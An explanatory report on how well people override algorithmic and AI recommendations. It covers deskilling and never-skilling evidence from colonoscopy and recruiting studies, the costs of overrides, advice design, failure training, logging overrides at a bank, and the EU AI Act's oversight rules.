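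Staff who use the system every day may make less effort because it is usually right, or lose skill through lack of practice (deskilling). Newcomers who replace those who leave have never worked without the system and may never acquire the skill (never-skilling).

These processes are easy to confuse because someone who has stopped concentrating and someone who has lost a skill would both do worse in a test without the system. Concentration can return at once, while a lost skill takes practice to recover. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect never-skilling, because newcomers have no earlier performance to compare against. To detect it, researchers have to compare newcomers who trained with the system to those who trained without it.

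### The ironies of automation

The worry that people lose the ability to override a system they use daily predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where automatic controls ran normal operations and a human operator watched for faults, ready to take over. Designers thought people were unreliable, so they automated what they could and left operators to handle the rest.

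Operators need manual skills to take over, but they can't practise them while the automation runs the process. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is behaving unusually, so they need more skill than normal.

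Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They come to understand a process by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators who ran a plant by hand also knew its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that knowledge.

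Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also anticipated the never-skilling argument. Automated plants of the time relied on the skills of monitoring staff who had once run the process by hand, and she pointed out that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

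Bainbridge supported parts of this argument with experiments, but did not follow operators over the years to measure what they lost. Her plant operators may do nothing for hours, unlike most of the staff who override recommendations. A judge or call screener, for example, decides every case and can practise on each one. How far her argument applies depends on how the work is organised. A screener who reads the records before seeing the score still does much of the original job, while one who approves a list of recommendations is closer to a plant operator.

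### Recruiters with better and worse advice

People can reasonably put less effort into checking a good system. Suppose a recruiter thinks an application is worth checking carefully only if the AI's recommendation has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. The recruiter will check the recommendations of an AI that is right 75% of the time, but not those of one that is right 85% of the time. If checking always revealed the right answer, the recruiter would make no mistakes with the weaker AI and would be wrong in 15% of cases with the stronger one.

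Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out a more general version of this model and tests it in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good enough.

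The recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. All recruiters learned whether they had been right on the first 12 applications. The other 32 counted towards the results, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

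| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

*Figures for the groups with AI combine the average for the group without it and Dell’Acqua's adjusted estimates of each AI's effect.*

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although they did not click on significantly more of the applicant's details. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. This suggests that the difference arose because weak advice made people work harder than usual, not because good advice made them work less.

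The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is much less firm. The difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker AI averaged about 7.4 and those with the better one about 7.2, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The advantage came mainly from recruiters who described themselves as experienced.

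The recruiters with the better AI caught too few of its errors, which fits "falling asleep," but they also rejected too much good advice. The figures imply that they overrode about half of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%, matching the recruiters who had a perfect AI.

The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that people overrode 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. Greater effort could explain part of the difference, but 95% seems implausibly high for people who were right only 72% of the time unaided, so the averages used in the calculation may not be exactly consistent with each other. The experiment took about an hour, which is too short for anyone to have lost a skill. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might restore the effort.

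### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. If the AI misses one, a doctor who is still searching carefully may find it, a kind of corrective override, but a doctor who waits for the marker will miss it too.

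Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on randomly chosen days. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

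Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature and found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

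The centres used AI on randomly chosen days, but the main comparison is between two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier, more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing in more than a third of cases. The study had no comparison centre that went without AI.

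Some of the fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell by 12 percentage points at one centre that began at 39.7%, and by less at the two centres that began at around 22%. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The drop among the men could be chance.

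Detection was also lower than before on days when doctors had AI, at 25.3%. A randomised trial had found that this product raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate on those days should have been about 34% if nothing else had changed. Doctors may have relied so heavily on the markers that they searched less carefully even when the AI was on, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The study cannot separate these explanations, but if the patients did have fewer adenomas, AI did less harm than the headline figure suggests.

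Trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI usually treat the procedures without it as normal care. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, as their main result suggests, these trials exaggerate AI's benefit.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which describes reduced effort more than lost skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Patients would be harmed either way, but a hospital could probably reverse a change of habit sooner than a loss of skill.

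### After the AI was removed in Norway

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000.

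| Share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the AI was gone, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting point. Six of the 13 doctors ended with lower rates than they began with, five with higher and two with about the same.

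This result is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the system was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit would mean a drop in detection from about 28% to 23%. In Poland, the adjusted odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Detection could have declined moderately in both countries, or declined in Poland and not in Norway, and either would fit the data.

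The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary and fade once people work without AI again, as one would expect if the cause was reduced effort. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on AI enough to lose anything, since it did not help them find more polyps.

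The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because beginners improve with practice, with or without AI. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the passage of time.

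Pedersen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. The doctors maintained their detection rates in procedures without AI after they began using it in others, and those who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal", but the doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

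### Newcomers who start with AI

The Norwegian trainees had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the AI. Many people now entering a profession will have had less practice than that without AI. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* collects surveys of early AI use. In Nigeria, 44% of the students surveyed had used AI during clinical training, and in Austria, 80% of 438 students had used it for their studies or assignments. The paper cautions that these figures are not direct evidence of impaired reasoning.

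Experiments show that beginners often cannot tell when AI is misleading them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. According to EndoAI (2026), the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. They were randomly split into three equal groups, which saw correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none.

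The misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Giving these students both kinds of explanation at work could therefore have made them less accurate overall. The size of the drop would depend on how often the AI was wrong, and the trial did not measure it because each group received only one kind of explanation.

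*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also found that medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. The students gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which practising physicians stayed as accurate as before when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

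Students sometimes do well with AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed patients more accurately than students without one. They were also more accurate than the model alone, so they evidently contributed something of their own.

None of these experiments tests never-skilling, because each measured how students performed while AI was advising them. A student who follows a misleading explanation today may learn to recognise such explanations after a year of practice with AI.

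*Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) cites several papers on how AI affects learning. Two of them are Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), on programmers working with an unfamiliar tool, and Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), on high-school mathematics.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments on learning, which found that AI often improves people's work while they use it but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The results vary substantially with how the interaction is designed, so a shortfall is not inevitable.

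Interviews with junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) suggest that learning on the job might suffer when people use AI. Most participants said that learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning through reading, research, and trial and error. Several thought that the effort of finding an answer had helped them remember it. These are their impressions of their own learning, and the researchers did not test what they knew.

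The same interviews point to a change in what juniors learn from senior colleagues. In 12 of 13 accounts, people no longer asked colleagues about syntax, the choice of library or other implementation details, because AI now answered those questions. Juniors still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall structure of the software. If Allegheny's newer screeners did learn to read the records from their seniors, a system that answered their questions about the records could stop them from learning that way too.

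### How much is evidence and how much is forecast

The never-skilling argument depends on a chain of claims, and the evidence weakens along the chain.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Many newcomers now learn with AI | Surveys of students support this |
| They acquire less unaided skill | Some short experiments and interviews support this, but results depend on how people use the AI |
| The shortfall lasts for years | This is a forecast |
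| It makes their overrides worse | This is mostly a forecast, and the hotline's juniors did as well as its seniors when scores were too low |

Much of the discussion of deskilling comes from medicine, where few studies have measured it. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a systematic review by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, covers 22 publications and calls never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". Six of the publications are interview studies of what people believe or expect, and the other 16 are reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Natali and colleagues conclude that most accounts are speculative or fragmented.

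Better data may be slow to arrive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that companies can record how millions of people use AI, but those records do not show what the users can do without it. Experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale of current AI use. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves a widespread loss of learning. However, the absence of proof is weak reassurance because few researchers have yet been able to observe such a loss.

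### Why the loss might not matter

Some skills may no longer be worth having. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, respondents reported reading less documentation when they used AI and learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially. They also reported becoming better at designing software and directing AI agents. The survey suggests that programmers break problems into parts less often with AI, but it does not establish whether that skill matters when directing AI. Requiring new staff to master every older technique could waste their time.

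The skills worth keeping for overrides are those that help people spot the system's mistakes. A screener doesn't need to calculate a family's risk by hand, but has to be able to read the records to notice that a score was calculated without half of them. An organisation may not know which skills will matter until an unfamiliar error appears. Bainbridge described this difficulty, which arises because operators have to take over in situations nobody planned for.

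AI may also help people learn. Natali and colleagues note that adaptive tutoring systems and suitably designed decision aids can build clinical judgement. One of the developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* described AI as "a tutor that's there for you". *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses a survey in which people who used diagnostic AI more, under senior clinicians' supervision, also reported better critical thinking, though people can misjudge their own thinking. Pedersen and colleagues had expected trainees to keep the gains they made with AI, but the Norwegian trial did not support this.

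The most important objection is that a decline in unaided performance does not by itself show that overrides have become worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. At first, staff override 50% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, so they correct 50 errors and make 45 new ones, a net gain of five correct decisions. A few years later, they are less able to decide cases alone but also less sure of themselves, and they override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones. They now correct 40 errors and make 18 new ones, a net gain of 22.

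With these invented figures, the original staff would do better only if more than about 23% of the recommendations were wrong. A serious fault could push the error rate that high. Loss of skill could therefore improve results in ordinary years but worsen them when the system breaks down and overrides are most needed. If staff lost skill without becoming more cautious, their overrides would be worse at any error rate.

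The colonoscopy studies do not show which of these has happened. They measured how often doctors found growths without AI, but not how often doctors using AI found growths that it had missed. A doctor's total detection rate with AI does not show this either, because it combines the growths the AI marked with those the doctor found independently.

Unaided skill also matters when there is no system to override. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that a cyber-attack or computer failure could suddenly deprive health professionals of AI. A hospital might need its doctors to keep practising without AI to prepare for such failures, even if it found that this practice made no difference to their overrides.

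## Which rules, information and training make overrides more accurate

Once everyone in an office uses an automated system, managers cannot easily give new staff years of experience without it. They can more easily change things like how much trouble an override causes, what staff see before deciding and how they train. If these conditions matter as much as a person's background, losing the staff who worked before the system arrived is less of a risk.

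### The price of an override

Many organisations discourage overrides without banning them. Staff may need a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny's screeners did to close a flagged report, or have to give written reasons. They may also expect more blame for a mistaken decision if the software had advised against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how this extra blame turns a recommendation into a default that people hesitate to override.

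Take a judge deciding whether to release a defendant. Let *D* be the harm from detaining someone who would have behaved well, and *R* the harm from releasing someone who then gets into trouble. A judge who cares only about these harms should release anyone whose chance of misconduct is below

*D* / (*D* + *R*)

Now add a personal cost, *P*, which the judge bears only after releasing someone against the system's advice who then gets into trouble. When the system recommends detention, the judge will release only people whose chance of misconduct is below

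*D* / (*D* + *R* + *P*)

If *D* is 1, *R* is 4 and *P* is 5, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. The judge will detain a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct, although release would do less expected harm. This happens even if the judge already used the recommendation sensibly to estimate the 15%.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that extra blame for a wrong override never improves decisions from the court's point of view and often makes them worse, because the judge stops acting on private information. In some settings, people make worse decisions with any recommendation than with none. The effect is largest where the outcome is hard to predict, since a judge who is certain of being right does not fear blame.

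The proof assumes that the judge would otherwise weigh the harms as the court wants. The hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study made too many exceptions, so some extra blame might have improved their choices.

Unlike blame, a form or a signature takes time whether or not the override is right. With the same values of *D* and *R*, paperwork that bothers the judge half as much as a needless detention also lowers the threshold to 10%. But if the paperwork bothers the judge more than a needless detention, the judge will never release anyone against the system's advice, even when the file plainly belongs to someone else. An organisation that requires approval therefore needs a quick way to override obvious errors.

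Making overrides harder in this way lowers both *h* and *f*, and the result depends on how much each falls. In the earlier example of a system that errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, *h* is 50%, *f* is 5% and the net gain is five correct decisions. If an approval rule cuts *h* to 30% and *f* to 1%, the net gain rises to 21. If it cuts *h* to 30% but *f* only to 4%, overriding causes a net loss of six.

There is some evidence that *h* falls when overriding takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. The effect on *f* matters just as much, so an organisation that introduces an approval rule should measure both.

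A default also does not ensure that people override it fairly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Alex Albright on a Kentucky reform that set a default bail decision from each defendant's risk score. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The paper also cites ethnographic research in a police department and a court, where staff who adopted algorithmic tools tended to move their discretion to less visible parts of the work. If a strict approval rule has the same effect, the official override rate could fall while staff depart from the system as often as before.

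### Advice aimed at the cases people find hard

McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies that a system should give one kind of recommendation less often if people follow it too readily. The model also suggests that a system should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that people use their own information without worrying about departing from a default.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes an online hiring game in which 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew the job each person had applied for but not their personality type, while the algorithm had data on the type but not the job. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants could see these patterns, so they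 needed little advice about engineers.

The researchers compared two algorithms that advised on every applicant. The ordinary algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a given personality type. The tailored algorithm ignored the engineers and recommended whatever was right for most of the rest. Their recommendations differed only for type E. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so the ordinary algorithm recommended hiring all five. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants would probably hire anyway, and two of the remaining three were bad, so the tailored algorithm recommended against hiring anyone of type E. Two other versions of the algorithms gave no recommendation for types B and C.

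| Advice that participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary, for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, withheld for two personality types | 78.8% |
| Tailored, withheld for two personality types | 80.1% |
| Tailored, for every applicant | 81.6% |

The best possible algorithm acting alone would have been right 76% of the time. Participants given ordinary advice only matched it, but the other three groups given advice did better than both the algorithm and unaided people. Most experiments have failed to find this result, which is called complementarity.

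The tailored advice was less accurate than the ordinary advice if taken literally. Anyone who followed all of it would have rejected every engineer of types A and E and been right only 72% of the time. Someone who hired every engineer and otherwise followed it would have been right 88% of the time. Participants given the tailored advice overrode more of it (about 26%, compared with 20% for the ordinary advice) and made better decisions. An organisation that chose between these algorithms by how accurate their recommendations were, or by how often staff accepted them, would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

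The experiment gives less support to withholding advice. Withholding some of it helped when the advice was ordinary but not when it was tailored, though the difference between the two tailored versions could easily be due to chance. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people find a more complicated system harder to use. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, and the benefits were clearer among the other 585.

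This would be harder to copy in a workplace. The researchers knew in advance which applicants people would judge well, but an employer would have to learn this from records of unaided decisions and their outcomes. McLaughlin and Spiess show how to use such records to find the kinds of case where reversing people's usual choice would improve results on average, and to give advice only in those cases. An organisation that starts using a system before collecting these records may lose the chance to target advice this way.

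The advice would also need updating if new staff no longer knew that engineers were a safe choice. Advice written for staff who knew this would lead the new staff to reject good engineers.

### What people see, and when they see it

Allegheny's screeners could make up for false zeros because the correct records were a few clicks away. Access to the sources should help wherever a system has misread the data, but only if people can check them without too much time or effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports from earlier research on automation bias that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

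More time to check recommendations should also help, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, reports that researchers disagree about whether time pressure worsens this bias and that the effect may depend on the task.

Explanations are not a reliable substitute for access to the sources. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports an experiment where explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Teams given explanations were no more accurate than teams given only the AI's answer and its confidence. By contrast, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the whole task. A link to the entry behind a score may therefore help a screener more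 than a paragraph that makes the score sound reasonable.

An organisation can also ask people to record a judgement before they see the recommendation, so that they look at the case while they have nothing to copy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. The recorded judgements also help to separate automation bias from mistakes the person would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* counted an error as automation bias only when someone gave the right answer first and then changed it to match the AI's wrong one.

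A judgement-first rule adds time to every case and may make people more reluctant to accept good advice. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, as some of the Douglas County caseworkers seemed to do, so the rule could raise *f* as well as *h*. When the system is accurate, even a small rise in *f* can cancel the benefit of a higher *h*.

People who are asked for their own judgement first still differ in how often they follow wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. But the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice that contradicted their first answer. Their training may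 have made them more resistant to wrong advice, or the academy may have selected people who already were.

### When a changed score does not change the decision

Lee and colleagues tested how much a score influences experts who can also see all the other information. During the 2022 cycle at a selective American university, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score predicted the applicant's chance of admission based on the university's past decisions. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first, but it did not determine who was admitted.

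The researchers built two versions of the model from slightly different years of data. The versions were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the officer saw the score from one version, chosen at random. This let the researchers vary the scores without using a model they knew to be worse.

When the two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officer saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officer saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and it did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores. Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, but mainly because the scores reflected qualities similar to those officers valued, not because seeing the score swayed officers.

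The experiment rules out a large influence but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and an increase of 1.1 points would raise a 4% chance of admission by more than a quarter. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but ignored score differences of a point or two. If they paid little attention to it, a faulty score would do little harm, but a good one would also do little to improve their decisions.

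The study also does not show that officers correct errors, because neither score was wrong and admissions have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues think the full application file, the officers' experience and the modest role given to the score may all have limited the score's influence, but they did not vary any of these. They cite a study of Virginia judges who saw risk scores when sentencing, which found that higher scores did lead to longer sentences. Those judges still made exceptions, notably for young defendants, and relied on the scores less over time.

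### Practising with a system that fails

Warning people that a system can fail may have less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm. The others were only told that failures might occur.

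Participants who had experienced missed alarms later relied on the alarms less blindly and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than other participants did, and were just as likely to act on a wrong one. The training seems to have taught them about the kind of failure they had seen, but little about other kinds. With only 24 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

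For most decisions in courts, hospitals and agencies, resisting wrong recommendations matters more than noticing that an alarm has failed to sound. Failure training for those jobs would need to include several types of wrong recommendation, along with plenty of right ones, or trainees might learn to distrust everything. That risk is real, because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing an aid's failures affected people more strongly than experiencing its successes.

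*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes, more pessimistically, that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That goes further than Bahner and colleagues' results, since their training reduced errors of omission, but it fits the evidence on wrong recommendations better.

Professional training does not reliably prevent people from following wrong AI advice either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below what the professionals achieved without AI. Further training may still reduce these errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the more senior of two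 groups of radiology trainees had about 90% lower odds of making an error by following the AI. That study had only 20 trainees, and seniority brings other experience besides training in how to use AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are also trained in AI. However, the extra benefit could come from accepting more good advice rather than from catching more bad advice.

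Practice without the system disrupts work more than the other options, because staff work more slowly or lose the benefit of good advice while they practise. The evidence that it improves overrides is still indirect. But an employer would also learn from regular sessions which cases its staff handle well alone, which it needs to know to tailor advice. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would avoid exposing anyone to extra mistakes.

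People who fail to catch wrong recommendations may sometimes lack motivation rather than ability. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the recommendations. The comparison doesn't show whether expertise or motivation explains the difference, but it suggests that rewarding careful checking could help even where training does not.

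### A year of overrides

An organisation can check whether any of these arrangements work by logging each recommendation, the final decision and the outcome. Imagine a bank whose system recommends approving or declining each loan application, while loan officers make the final decision. The bank's log for one year might look like this:

| Recommendation | Officer's decision | Applications | What the bank later learns |
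|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 6,400 | 320 borrowers defaulted |
| Approve | Decline (override) | 600 | Nothing |
| Decline | Approve (override) | 400 | 280 borrowers repaid, 120 defaulted |
| Decline | Decline | 2,600 | Nothing |

Officers approved 400 loans against the system's advice, and 280 of those overrides were corrective. In the net-gain formula, *eh* is 280 out of the 3,000 recommendations to decline and (1 − *e*)*f* is 120 out of 3,000. Overriding therefore produced 160 more correct decisions, which raised accuracy on recommendations to decline by 5.3 percentage points.

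The bank can calculate this gain without knowing *e*, *h* or *f* separately, because it knows the result of every such override. It cannot calculate *h*, because it doesn't know how many of the 2,600 rejected applicants would have repaid. Officers caught every wrong recommendation to decline if none of those applicants would have repaid, but only about 10% if all of them would have.

The 600 applications that officers declined against advice are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how many of those applicants would have defaulted. These overrides added 600 correct decisions if all of them would have, and removed 600 if none would have. The net effect of all the year's overrides could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 440 correct decisions to a gain of 760. For the overrides to have produced a net gain, at least 37% of the 600 applicants would have had to default. Only 5% of the borrowers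 approved on the system's advice defaulted, so officers would have to be very good at spotting bad risks to reach that share.

The bank faces the same selective labels problem as the bail researchers. McLaughlin and Spiess list this problem among the main obstacles to designing better recommendations from past decisions. More years of the same log would not solve it. Neither would comparing the 600 with approved borrowers who have similar records, since officers may have declined the 600 for reasons that are not in the records.

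The bank could instead approve 60 of the 600 at random. If 12 of them defaulted, the estimated default rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Even the top of that range, 30%, is below 37%, so the bank could conclude that the year's overrides had made its decisions less accurate. The best estimate is a net loss of 200.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a borrower who would have repaid, it should lend only when the chance of default is below one in six. The 400 approvals against advice raised accuracy, but they would have lost the bank money because 30% of those borrowers defaulted. The 600 refusals lowered accuracy but may have saved money. Their estimated default rate of 20% is above one in six, although a sample of 60 is too small to be sure.

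The bank could run a simpler test by allowing overrides on a random half of applications, blocking them on the rest, and comparing profits. A declined application earns nothing, so the bank would know its profit on every application without learning what rejected applicants would have done. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a similar comparison for choosing between sets of recommendations. A child-protection agency could not ethically block a worker's decision to investigate just to complete its data. It would have to rely on old cases, or on differences between workers who receive similar cases by chance.

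### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the power to override and the people who hold it. Under the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

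The Act usually lets the organisation using the system decide how hard it should be to override. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although it allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This makes it harder to follow the system, whereas approval rules usually require a second person's agreement to depart from it.

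The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Those logs need not contain the officer's decision or the eventual outcome, and six months is too short to learn whether most loans will be repaid. A bank that met only these minimum requirements could not carry out the check described above.

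Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards, most of which are still unfinished.

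The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI knew enough about it, but now they have to take measures to support employees in gaining that knowledge. The separate requirement for competent and trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much responsibility for automation bias on providers and neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause that bias. A provider can warn about over-reliance in a manual, but the employer decides how much time staff have for each case. The paper also notes that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is difficult to enforce.

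In 2022 Ben Green, who researches how governments use algorithms, questioned more broadly whether people can provide the protection that oversight rules depend on. According to Lee and colleagues, he also showed that such rules have repeatedly been used to justify introducing systems whose underlying problems nobody had fixed. The AI Act is open to the same objection. It requires overseers to be competent, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations overseers catch or how many right ones they reject.
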